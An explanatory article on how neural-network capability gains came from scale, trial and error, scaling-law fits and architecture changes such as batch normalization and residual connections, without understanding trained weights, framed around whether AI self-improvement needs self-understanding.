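# AI capability gains made without understanding trained weights

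## What does it mean to improve a network without understanding its weights?

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which developers train a neural network on examples of a task instead of writing rules for it. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long chain of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and training adjusts them until the outputs are useful. Today's chatbots and coding agents all use neural networks, the largest of which have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Developers can read the value of every weight, but for nearly all of them, nobody knows what the weight contributes to an answer.

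The systems have still improved enormously. Developers have made them larger, collected better data, and changed their architecture and the procedure that adjusts their weights. Developers can find such improvements by trying changes, calculating what should work, monitoring measurements during training, or studying how an existing network works internally. How often they needed that last method in the past bears on whether an AI system could design better successors without understanding its own internal workings.

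### What the developer chooses and what training fills in

Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) shows the whole procedure on a very small scale. Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, wrote 200 lines of Python that train a language model on 32,000 names so that it can make up new ones. The program splits each name into tokens, the units that a language model reads and writes. Its 27 possible tokens are the 26 letters and a marker that separates one name from the next. Commercial models use longer tokens, often whole words.

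The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026) lists modest settings: 16 numbers to represent each token, a window of 16 tokens, and one layer. These determine how many weights there are and where they sit in the network. The network uses 27 × 16 = 432 weights to represent the 27 tokens, 256 to represent the positions in a name, 1,024 for a component called attention, 2,048 for a component that processes each position separately, and another 432 to turn the result into a score for each token, for a total of 4,192. The code does not specify the values of these weights, which start out random.

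Training then repeats one step a thousand times. The program takes a name, say "emma", and runs the network on its letters. At each position the network computes a series of intermediate values, its activations, and from them 27 raw scores, or logits, one for each token that might come next. A function called softmax turns the logits z into proportions that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

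The loss is −ln p, where p is the proportion the network gave to the letter that came next. It is close to zero when p is near 1 and large when p is near 0. An untrained network gives every token roughly 1/27, so the loss starts near ln 27, which is about 3.3.

Next comes the gradient. Working backwards through the calculation with the chain rule, the program finds for every weight w how much the loss L would change if w went up a little. It then moves each weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

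w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that the developer sets. With a learning rate of 0.01, a weight of 0.50 with a gradient of 0.2 becomes 0.498. microgpt uses a refinement called Adam, which also takes earlier gradients into account, and steadily lowers the learning rate over the run. After 1,000 steps, the loss falls to about 2.37, which means the model gives the right letter a probability of about 1 in 11 on a geometric average, up from 1 in 27.

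Karpathy wrote the 200 lines of code, and the gradient steps produced the 4,192 numbers. Nobody chose the value 0.498, and nothing in the code describes what the numbers do. The training recipe is everything a developer settles before and during a run: the architecture (how the parts of the network fit together), the data, the optimizer that carries out the gradient steps, the learning-rate schedule, the numerical precision and the objective. Karpathy remarks that beyond what his file contains, "everything else is just efficiency", but efficiency covers a great deal. Many of the changes that separate a toy from a commercial model either let developers train more weights on more text for the same money or lower the loss achieved with the same amount of computation.

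Developers train commercial language models in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text, and developers judge the result by validation loss, the average prediction error on text held out from training. In post-training, they turn this text predictor into an assistant by training it further on sample answers or by using reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers more than others and uses the gradient step to make the well-rewarded ones more likely. Improvements increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of that year's International AI Safety Report.

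Nearly all of these models are transformers, which stack many layers of two components, attention and a feed-forward block, where microgpt has only one layer. Attention lets each position in a text take in information from earlier positions. For each position, the network computes three short lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current position's query with the keys of the positions up to and including it to get logits, turns these into proportions with softmax, and uses the proportions to mix the values. After "the dogs near the fence", a network predicting the next word might give "dogs" a large share, since the verb depends on it. The feed-forward block then works on each position separately. Developers design these components, but which words get a large share, and for what purpose, depends on the weights.

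### Four ways to find a change

Suppose a developer wants to lower the validation loss of a small language model. She might train ten networks, each with a different replacement for the activation function in the feed-forward block, and keep the one with the lowest loss without knowing why its loss was lowest. This is trial and error, a method that includes ablations, experiments in which a researcher removes or changes one part of a recipe and measures the effect.

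A researcher might instead use mathematics to work out a change. If a unit in the network adds up 64 independent products, each with a variance of 1, the sum has a variance of 64 and a typical size of 8, and after a few layers the numbers grow too large. So she makes the starting weights eight times smaller. This change counts as theory because she derived it before there was any trained network to look at. It would also count as theory if she had derived it from the memory limits of her chips.

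Suppose the loss jumps up in the middle of a researcher's training run. She has been recording the largest attention logit at every step, and the log shows that it climbed from 10 to 500 just before the jump. She caps it at 50, and the jumps stop. She based this change on training statistics. She knows that a number grew too large, but not which words the network was relating to which, or why.

Mechanistic insight, meaning knowledge of what particular weights compute, takes more work. For example, a researcher traces one group of attention weights and finds that it locates the previous occurrence of the current word and copies whatever followed it. The copying fails when that occurrence is more than 200 tokens back, and she traces the failure to the position encoding she chose. When she changes the encoding, the loss falls.

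Most real cases can be separated by asking whether someone who saw only the code, the hardware and the final score could have found the change. The answer is clearly yes for the ten functions and the smaller starting weights, and no for the position encoding, at least not by the route she took. The capped logit is harder to classify. She had to look inside the network, so the answer is strictly no, but she read only a size there and could act on it without knowing anything about what the network had learned. That is the reason for keeping training statistics separate from mechanistic insight.

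One weakness of the test is that "could have" is too permissive. With unlimited attempts, someone could find any change, including the new position encoding, by typing random code and checking the score. A developer with a list of ten encodings might well have found that one in an afternoon. The question only makes sense for a realistic number of attempts, and nobody can say exactly what that number is. Read this way, mechanistic insight is never strictly necessary, but it can shorten the search, perhaps by a lot.

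Gains that begin with an intuition are harder to classify in practice. A developer may picture a network's layers as interfering with one another, add a bypass for that reason, and see the loss drop. If she never examined the weights and would have removed the bypass had the score not improved, the gain is best attributed to trial and error. Her picture, which may have been wrong, only helped her choose what to try. But some researchers have spent years looking inside networks, and their intuitions probably draw on what they saw there. Published papers rarely show how much, so some cases will remain uncertain.

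MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) recounts how two OpenAI researchers, Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, tried to get a language model to add two numbers. The models memorized the sums they had seen and failed on new ones. Then the pair accidentally left some experiments running for days instead of hours and found that a model had learned to add. They called the phenomenon grokking. The discovery required only an accidentally long run and a score showing that the model could add, and researchers were still arguing about the explanation when the article appeared.

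In the same article, MIT Technology Review attributes the rapid advances of the previous decade more to trial and error than to understanding. Mikhail Belkin, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, compares the field's recipes there to alchemy. These are impressions from well-placed people, and neither rests on a count of improvements. The understanding they find missing is mostly a mathematical theory of why networks can handle examples they have never seen. A field could lack that theory and still have got some of its best ideas from studying how networks work inside. Finding out whether it did requires examining the improvements one by one.

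### Seed AI and the complexity brake

Understanding was central to an early and influential account of self-improving machines. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, described a seed AI as "an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Self-improvement is recursive when each improvement can make the system better at finding the next one.

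Yudkowsky sorted the stages of a seed AI by how much of itself it understands. At the lowest stage, it resembles an optimizing compiler, which makes code run faster without changing the algorithm. At the next, it understands what a piece of code is for and can replace one method with another that serves the same purpose. Later, it can connect simple measures of usefulness with specific algorithms, which lets it invent and test new ones. At the highest stage he listed, it can connect an abstract concept of intelligence to its own thinking, and that thinking to its source code. A young seed AI would have to work on small parts of itself, using clear performance measures that the programmers supply. Yudkowsky considered blind variation followed by testing the degenerate case, the method of evolution, and asked why anyone building an AI would use it.

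He did not rule it out, however. Evolution had arrived at general intelligence without possessing any, if very slowly, and he granted that in theory a machine might do the same. (Four years later, Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, said that many of his opinions had changed since the paper.)

LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines a seed AI as one that improves itself by rewriting its own source code. When people have written all of a program by hand, whoever understands the source code understands how the program works. In deep learning, it is possible to understand the source code without understanding the trained network. A system could understand and improve every line of microgpt, for example, without knowing what the model's 4,192 weights do. A seed AI that understood itself only to this extent would know how the code that made it works, but not how most of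 what that code produced works. The 2002 account was not designed to address whether that would be enough for self-improvement.

The best-known sceptical argument relies just as heavily on understanding. In 2011 Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in reply to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected machine intelligence to overtake human intelligence by 2045 because he thought technological progress accelerates exponentially. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out their argument that faster hardware is not enough without the right software, and that getting this software requires people to understand the brain in scientific detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these likely by 2045.

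Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake: as scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialized knowledge to describe it and must keep extending their theories. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* reproduces a passage in which they use the brain as an example. A computer's memory consists of billions of identical transistors, but evolution and environment have shaped each structure in the brain individually, so closer study keeps revealing more variation. "The more we learn, the more we realize there is to know", they write in the extract in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011). They did not expect this to go on forever, since the brain is finite, but they expected it to set the pace for the foreseeable future. *Existential risk from AI* quotes a sentence in which they apply the argument to machines, saying that people cannot create the software without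 a scientifically deep understanding of cognition.

Cannon (2011) objected to that step almost at once in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, arguing that the singularity does not require understanding because scanning technology lets people simulate systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves had already given a fair answer in their article, using an example that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy does not explain how the bird flies, and a brain scan is likewise of little use to someone who does not know how the parts behave. AI Impacts raises an objection that is harder to answer, which is that Allen and Greaves make only qualitative claims about the speed of research, and "progress is slow and there is far to go" does not imply anything about whether research will get there by a given year.

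Developers built deep learning systems without first understanding the brain or copying it. They built the software from scratch, but most of it consists of weights set by gradient steps rather than code they wrote. Understanding of how these networks work still lags behind their capabilities. According to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, even developers often find it difficult to predict how and why their models acquire new capabilities.

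None of this refutes the complexity brake. People can train a network without understanding it, but they may not be able to keep improving it that way. If developers had to work out what the weights of each generation compute before they could build the next, the brake would apply to networks much as Allen and Greaves applied it to brains, and it would probably slow progress more as the networks grew. But if the gains so far needed only the code, the hardware and a score, with perhaps a few diagnostic measurements, the brake in its 2011 form may not limit progress (later writers have given it other forms). An AI system that searches for better recipes in the same way might then get further than its understanding of itself would suggest. Which of these is closer to the truth depends on how developers found the changes that worked.

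## How much of the progress came from scale, and how much from better recipes and data?

Part of the progress in language models came from scale. Developers bought more chips, ran them for longer and trained larger networks on more text, and no discovery is needed to explain the gains from doing so. The rest came from better recipes and better data, which got more out of each calculation. The question of whether anyone needed to understand trained weights applies only to this second part. Its size is hard to measure, and careful estimates for roughly the same decade range from under a hundredfold to over twenty-thousandfold, depending on what the researchers measured and at what scale.

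### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. They express the benefit of a better recipe as compute saved. If an old recipe needs 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach a validation loss of 3.0 and a new one needs 2 × 10¹⁸, the new recipe has a compute-equivalent gain of 4. A developer who adopts it can reach the same loss with a quarter of the compute, or use as much compute as before to train a model that would have needed four times as much with the old recipe.

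The figure of 4 holds only for that loss. To reach a loss of 2.5, the old recipe might need 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP and the new one 3 × 10¹⁹, a 20-fold gain. The recipes are the same as before, but the gain is scale-dependent, meaning that it grows with the size of the run. Much of the disagreement about past progress is over how many of the gains were scale-dependent.

### The estimate of 22,000

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the estimate that most later work starts from. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, each with its size, its amount of training text, its publication date and its loss on standard test texts. Then they fitted a curve in which the passing of time works like extra resources:

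L = A / (N·e^(α′t))^α + B / (D·e^(β′t))^β

N is the number of parameters (weights), D is the number of training tokens, and t is the number of years since a reference date. A model from a later year performs as if it had more parameters and more training tokens than it does, and the fitted rates α′ and β′ measure how much more. Together, these rates imply that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

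From 2014 to 2023, that pace amounts to a little over 14 halvings, or a factor of about 22,000. The compute developers used for a training run grew about a million-fold over the same years, so on a logarithmic scale, slightly under two thirds of the combined growth came from using more compute. Ho and colleagues separately calculated what lowered the loss, and they attribute 60 to 95% of the reduction to scaling and the remaining 5 to 40% to better algorithms.

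The paper describes its extrapolation to 22,000 as naive. No model in its data beats another by even 10,000 times. Its method also doesn't separate better text from better algorithms, because either one makes a model look as if it had seen more tokens.

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises a more basic objection. The fitted curve assumes that all laboratories in a given year are equally skilled, but skill varies and probably affects how much data a laboratory chooses to use. If the best laboratories also have the largest datasets, the fit attributes some of the effect of skill to data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If the best laboratories use less data because they can win without it, the fit overestimates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, where true progress was 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when skill and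 dataset size had a moderate positive correlation and 93% when the correlation was equally strong but negative.

Nobody knows which way the correlation runs, but Whitfill offers one hint. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed give about 0.37 for β, the exponent for how fast more data lowers the loss, while Ho's team got about 0.04. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by β, so a β nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. Whitfill calls this a first pass, and Ho's team had attributed the discrepancy to the size of the models in their dataset. Because growth compounds, applying the correction to the whole estimate would shrink it from 22,000 to about 3. Experiments described below found a larger gain than that from a single change of architecture, so the factor of nine is better evidence that the fit is fragile than of the true rate. Anson Ho, writing in the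 newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, concedes that the objection is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

### Adding up the known innovations

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reach the same total by adding up its parts. Their figures have changed between versions of the paper, and those given here are from the current one. They began with ablations on a transformer of only 3.6 million parameters, changing one component at a time and measuring the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

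The individual gains were modest. A newer way of encoding each token's position gave a gain of 1.44, a newer activation function gave 1.17, and the optimizer AdamW gave 1.67 over plain gradient descent. The largest gain, 1.87, came from moving the step that rescales the activations from after each component to before it. The choice among common learning-rate schedules made less than a 5% difference.

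They then compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modelling before 2017 and that reads a text one token at a time while keeping a running summary. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the two networks should differ by a factor of 21.7, but when trained side by side they differed by a factor of 7.9. The combined effect was also smaller than predicted within the transformer family, where undoing four improvements at once should have lost a factor of 3.55 but lost only 1.33.

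Developers tune the parts of a recipe to work together, so removing one part does extra damage. An ablation, which measures a part's contribution by removing it, counts that damage as part of the contribution. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might well run worse than it did in the Model T. Multiplying the gains reported in separate papers will therefore overstate the total, possibly by a lot.

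Some innovations are hard to test in such small models. One is the mixture of experts, a transformer with many feed-forward blocks, only a few of which run for each token. The group took values for these innovations from other papers: about 2 for mixtures of experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained if 22,000 is right.

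Their explanation is that the gain from the transformer grows with scale. They trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and subtracted 1.9 from every loss as the part that no model can remove, since text is never fully predictable. What remained fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for transformers and C^−0.067 for LSTMs, where C is the training compute. Because the exponents differ, the gap keeps widening. It was 7.9 where the remaining loss stood at 3.4 and 29 where it stood at 2.5. Extended to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model's budget in 2023, the fitted lines give this breakdown:

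| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other changes, including mixtures of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

This is still 6.5 times short of 22,000, a gap that better data or a long tail of small innovations might fill.

The figure of 3,360 depends on a long extrapolation. The LSTM runs stopped at around 10¹⁷ FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the budget in the table, so a small error in a slope produces a large error in the total. If the difference between the two exponents is off by a quarter in either direction, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860 when the line must still pass through the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and from 17 to 2.16 million when it need not. The LSTMs may also have performed worse than they could have, because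 developers have had years to learn how to scale transformers and, as Gundlach and colleagues admit, nobody has searched as hard for the best way to scale an LSTM. Ho, discussing an earlier version of the paper for Epoch AI, gave its total as over 20,000 at 10²³ FLOP and called the extrapolation heroic.

The small-scale measurements are more reliable. Most individual changes help by less than a factor of 2, and they help less in combination than separately. The transformer's lead over the LSTM was already growing within the range the group tested.

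### Why the rate depends on the reference model

Scale dependence makes it unclear what a rate of algorithmic progress means. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes imagines that developers switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then changed only the size of their runs. If the transformer's advantage is ten times larger at 2025 budgets than at 2018 budgets, the method used by Ho's team would register a tenfold improvement in algorithms over that period, even though developers were only "milking" one old idea with more compute.

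Gundlach and colleagues consider a similar case, a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained on budgets that grow every year. The compute-equivalent gain of these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but for the same models it stays at 2 when measured against ordinary transformers.

This could also be why Ho's team saw no slowdown after the transformer arrived, even though later inventions seem minor by comparison. The more of the growth this explains, the fewer new discoveries are needed to explain the rest. It also means that an idea that helps only at scale will seem useless to any person or machine testing it on small models.

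### Separating data from recipes

None of these estimates measured the effect of better training text directly. Gundlach and colleagues took their figure from the literature and grant that the newest datasets might have a larger effect. Researchers tested the effect of training text in an experiment published in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published model recipe and one public text collection. The recipes ranged from that of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to that of OLMo-2. The texts ranged from OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered crawl of the web. They then trained new models using combinations of these recipes and texts, with budgets of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

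The models were compared by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They could not be compared by loss, since a model does best on text that resembles its own training data. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data contributed a factor of 12.0 and six years of better recipes a factor of 3.7.

The researchers describe the recipe and data gains as largely independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect accounts for 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. Measured in compute, the gains overlap much more than that suggests. The 2025 recipe and 2025 data together multiplied efficiency by 1.57 a year, or by about 15 over six years. Multiplying the separately measured gains, 12.0 and 3.7, gives 44, so here too that method overstates the combined gain.

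The experiment may overstate how much data matters. A small model has little capacity, so the quality of its training text matters a great deal. Mediocre text does less harm to a large model, and strict filtering may leave it with too little to train on. The benchmarks also favour a certain kind of text. Models trained on the Pile, a broad collection that includes patents and legal opinions, scored worse than those trained on the older and much smaller OpenWebText, probably as much because of the benchmark questions as the quality of the collection. The experiment also understates how much recipes matter, since many changes to them mainly keep very large runs from breaking down or running out of memory, and a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP is too small to have those problems.

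Even so, other evidence points the same way. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. His best guess is that efficiency currently improves tenfold each year. At that pace, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, and he doubts that the differences in architecture could account for that. He thinks the best argument for data comes from Beren Millidge, who points to the move from raw web pages to heavily processed text, much of it written by other models and aimed at the tasks that developers care about. Companies that supply such data had annual revenues of around a billion dollars. Ho adds that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by gains that depend on scale.

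Byrnes tried a similar breakdown on a single case. Karpathy, who wrote microgpt, also published nanochat, a program that trains a model for about $73 that matches GPT-2 on a standard set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training the original GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000. Byrnes divides the 600-fold fall in cost into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better architecture and training methods, 2.5 for running the hardware more efficiently and 8 for better data. He says that he is no expert, has never trained a language model and chose the numbers as a plausible story, so they are only a sanity check. His split puts better data ahead of better recipes, as the experiment with recipes and datasets did, but by a much smaller margin of 8 to 5, compared with 12.0 to 3.7 in the experiment.

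Ho's 80% confidence range for the overall pace is a factor of 2 to 50 per year. It includes post-training, which the other estimates mostly leave out, and he says his guess might change from day to day. His number, Byrnes's and the two totals of 22,000 and 3,360 don't measure quite the same thing, because they cover different years and scales and use different measures (loss on fixed text, benchmark scores or dollars). In the direct tests, the published improvements to the transformer recipe since about 2018 consistently combine to a single-digit factor at small scale.

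### How researchers found the scaling rules

The second-largest item in the table above, the factor of 3.7, came from correcting a mistake. A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model trained on less text and a smaller model trained on more. Each token costs about 6 FLOP per parameter, 2 for running the network forwards and 4 for working out the gradients, which gives

C ≈ 6 × N × D

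for N parameters and D tokens. Doubling the model therefore means halving the text.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained many transformers, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and plotted their losses. On logarithmic axes, the points fell close to straight lines over many orders of magnitude. Doubling the number of parameters, for instance, lowered the loss by about 5%, as long as data was not the limit. The network's depth and width hardly mattered if the total number of parameters stayed the same. From the fitted lines, the researchers calculated that the best model size grows with training compute C as C^0.73 and the best amount of text only as C^0.27, so most of any extra compute should go into a bigger model.

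Developers followed this advice, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces GPT-3 and other very large models to it. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on the same number of tokens.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) returned to the question in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, using over 400 training runs and models of up to 16 billion parameters. In one of their three methods, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes for each, giving every model as much text as the budget allowed. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because the smallest models lacked capacity and the largest had seen too little text. The researchers fitted a parabola to the losses for each budget and drew a line through the nine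 minimums. With all three methods, they found that the best model size and amount of text grow almost equally fast, each roughly with the square root of compute.

Chinchilla, the model used to test the rule, was trained with as much compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens). It beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, it scored 67.5%, over seven points higher than Gopher.

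Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, and *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) supported it with experiments on a different body of text. It makes the allocation easy to calculate. With D = 20N, the cost is 6 × N × 20N = 120N². A budget of 1.2 × 10²² FLOP gives N² = 10²⁰, so the model should have 10 billion parameters and train on 200 billion tokens. The earlier rule, in the form in which Gundlach and colleagues restate it, spends the same budget very differently:

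| Rule | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 rule | 47 billion | 42 billion | 2.22 |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.13 |

The losses come from the curve that Hoffmann's team fitted to their runs, L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28. The difference between 2.22 and 2.13 looks small, but a developer who divided the budget well could reach 2.22 with a little over a quarter of the compute. The exact ratio of tokens to parameters matters much less. For the same compute, the formula gives the lowest loss for a model of 5.6 billion parameters trained on about 360 billion tokens, and that loss also rounds to 2.13.

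The mistake of 2020 had several causes. Hoffmann and colleagues blame the learning-rate schedule. The loss improves as the learning rate comes down over a run. Kaplan's team used one schedule for all their runs and judged shorter training by the loss partway through, when the learning rate was still high. This made short runs look worse than they were, because a run planned to stop at that point would have finished with a lower loss. At small budgets, where good runs are short, it therefore seemed better to train a smaller model for longer. The bias faded at large budgets, so the best model size appeared to rise faster with compute than it does.

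Later research, summarized by Gundlach and colleagues, adds that the models were too small, that a fixed-length warm-up took up too much of the short runs, and that the parameter count left out the embeddings, the weights that represent the tokens. Kaplan and colleagues excluded embeddings on purpose because the points then lay on a cleaner line. But embeddings make up nearly all the parameters in a very small model. With their vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a transformer with 2 layers and a width of 128 has 6.4 million parameters in its embeddings and about 0.4 million elsewhere. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, embeddings are only about a twentieth of the total. The count without embeddings therefore grows much faster than the full count as models get larger, which also exaggerated how quickly models should grow.

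The mistake took two years to notice partly because it wasted almost no compute at first. The formula that Gundlach's team derived for the wasted compute gives a factor of about 1.0 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1.9 at 10²¹ and 7.3 at 10²³. The rule worked well in the range it came from, and wasted a lot of compute only when developers applied it to runs thousands of times larger. Byrnes makes this point and adds that exposing the error took a series of large and costly training runs. On his reading, the correction came quite soon after the error began to matter.

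The newer rule minimizes loss for a given training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. Since small models are cheaper to run, developers now train them on far more text than the rule suggests. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) notes that Meta's Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters, trained on a reported 15 trillion tokens, over ten times the Chinchilla amount.

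Both scaling rules came from unusually large and orderly trial and error. The researchers varied network size and the amount of data, recorded the loss and fitted curves to the results. Hoffmann's team took the general form of their formula from statistical theory but estimated every number in it from the runs. When the first rule turned out to be wrong, researchers corrected it with better-planned runs. Neither team had to look at what any of the networks had learned.

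## Were the explanations given for new architectures correct?

Developers can use scaling rules to decide how large a network to build, but not how to design its parts. The designs came from papers that proposed a component, offered a reason why it should help and reported a better score. The score is good evidence that the component works but weak evidence for the proposed reason, since the component might work for a different reason. Later researchers tested the reason separately for some of the most widely used designs.

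### Batch normalization

During training, a network processes its examples in small groups called mini-batches. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed a layer that takes the values x of one unit across the mini-batch, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ:

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

y = γ·x̂ + β

The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and γ and β are weights that let the network undo the normalization if that lowers the loss. If a unit has the values 2, 4, 6 and 8, their mean and variance are both 5, so normalization turns the values into about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

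Ioffe and Szegedy, both at Google, reasoned that every gradient step changes a network's earlier layers, so each later layer must keep readjusting as the distribution of its inputs drifts. They called this drift internal covariate shift and expected that reducing it through normalization would speed up training. As evidence, they trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits and plotted the inputs of one typical unit, which drifted much less with normalization than without it.

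Batch normalization made training much faster. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the original image classifier needed 31 million training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy. Adding batch normalization cut this to 13.3 million. Also raising the learning rate fivefold and making several smaller changes to the training setup cut it to 2.1 million. Without batch normalization, the same increase in learning rate made the original network's weights grow too large for the computer to represent.

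Ali Rahimi made the explanation a main target of a 2017 award speech in which he likened deep learning to alchemy, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) objected that the 2015 paper presents speculation as technical fact, in terms too vague to be clearly true or false, and that other researchers had repeated the explanation as well known.

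Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, trained an image classifier without batch normalization, with it, and with it plus random noise added after each normalization layer. The noise had a different mean and variance at every step, which reintroduced the shift in each layer's inputs and made it larger than in the network without normalization. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalization and much better than the one without it.

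The original account could still be right if each normalization layer removes some of the noise added before it, so that the shift never builds up. That might be why the same noise stopped the unnormalized network from training at all. But Santurkar's team also measured the shift by comparing each layer's gradient before and after updating all the earlier layers. If normalization protected a layer from changes in earlier layers, the two gradients should have been more alike with batch normalization. They were often less alike. In a simplified network of 25 linear layers, they were almost unrelated with batch normalization, while the same network without it showed hardly any shift.

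Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalization makes the loss smoother as a function of the weights. A gradient describes the slope only at the current point, so a long step is risky if the slope changes quickly. When they measured how much the gradient changed as they moved along it, the change was nearly 100 times smaller with batch normalization, especially early in training. They also proved bounds that support this explanation under fairly mild assumptions.

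This account is disputed too. If the curvature in some direction exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate, each step overshoots the minimum in that direction and lands farther from it than it started. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen et al., 2021) found that training drifts to places where the curvature is about 2/η, with or without batch normalization. It found no evidence that batch normalization makes the loss smoother along the training path, at least when every step uses the whole training set.

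Researchers agree more widely that batch normalization makes the learning rate easier to choose. Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Batch Normalization*, concluded from experiments that its main benefit is to permit larger learning rates. The 2015 paper had already described part of the mechanism. Doubling all of a layer's weights halves their gradient but leaves the layer's normalized output unchanged, because the division in normalization cancels the doubling. Weights that have grown too large therefore receive smaller updates. Arora, Li and Lyu (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization*, proved that because of this property, training still converges when the learning rate for normalized layers' weights stays at an untuned constant, such as 0.3.

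The International Conference on Machine Learning gave Ioffe and Szegedy its Test of Time Award in 2025. The award talk was subtitled "the right, the wrong, and the unexpected", and according to *BatchNorm ten years on* (2025), the speaker reviewed later research for and against the explanations.

### Residual connections

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), published the same year as batch normalization, reported the puzzling result that adding layers to a network could increase its error. On ImageNet, plain networks, which simply stack layers, had an error of 27.94% with 18 layers and 28.54% with 34. The deeper network also did worse on its own training images, so memorization of those images does not explain its higher error.

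This should not happen if training works well. One can build a 34-layer network that matches the 18-layer one by copying the 18 layers and having the rest pass their input on unchanged. A solution at least as good therefore exists, and gradient descent fails to find it. He's team, then at Microsoft Research, guessed that layers find it hard to learn to leave their input alone, and added a shortcut around every pair of layers:

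y = x + F(x)

Here x is the input and F is what the two layers compute. Training only has to push the weights in F towards zero for the layers to leave x unchanged. The shortcuts added no weights, and with them the error was 27.88% for 18 layers and 25.03% for 34. The team then trained networks of up to 152 layers and won that year's ImageNet competition.

Kaiming He and colleagues thought it unlikely that vanishing gradients, which become too small to train the early layers, had held back the plain networks. Those networks used batch normalization, and their measured gradients had a healthy size. The researchers left the cause to future work, and several groups later studied it.

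Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, pointed out that shortcuts create many paths of different lengths. Two blocks in a row compute x + F₁(x) + F₂(x + F₁(x)), so a signal has four routes through them, and n blocks give it 2ⁿ. In a network of 110 layers, they found that most of the gradient came through paths only 10 to 34 layers deep. They also found that deleting a single layer from a trained network ruined the performance of a plain network but hardly affected a residual one. On this view, shortcuts help because they give the gradient short routes, and a very deep residual network behaves in some respects like a shallower one.

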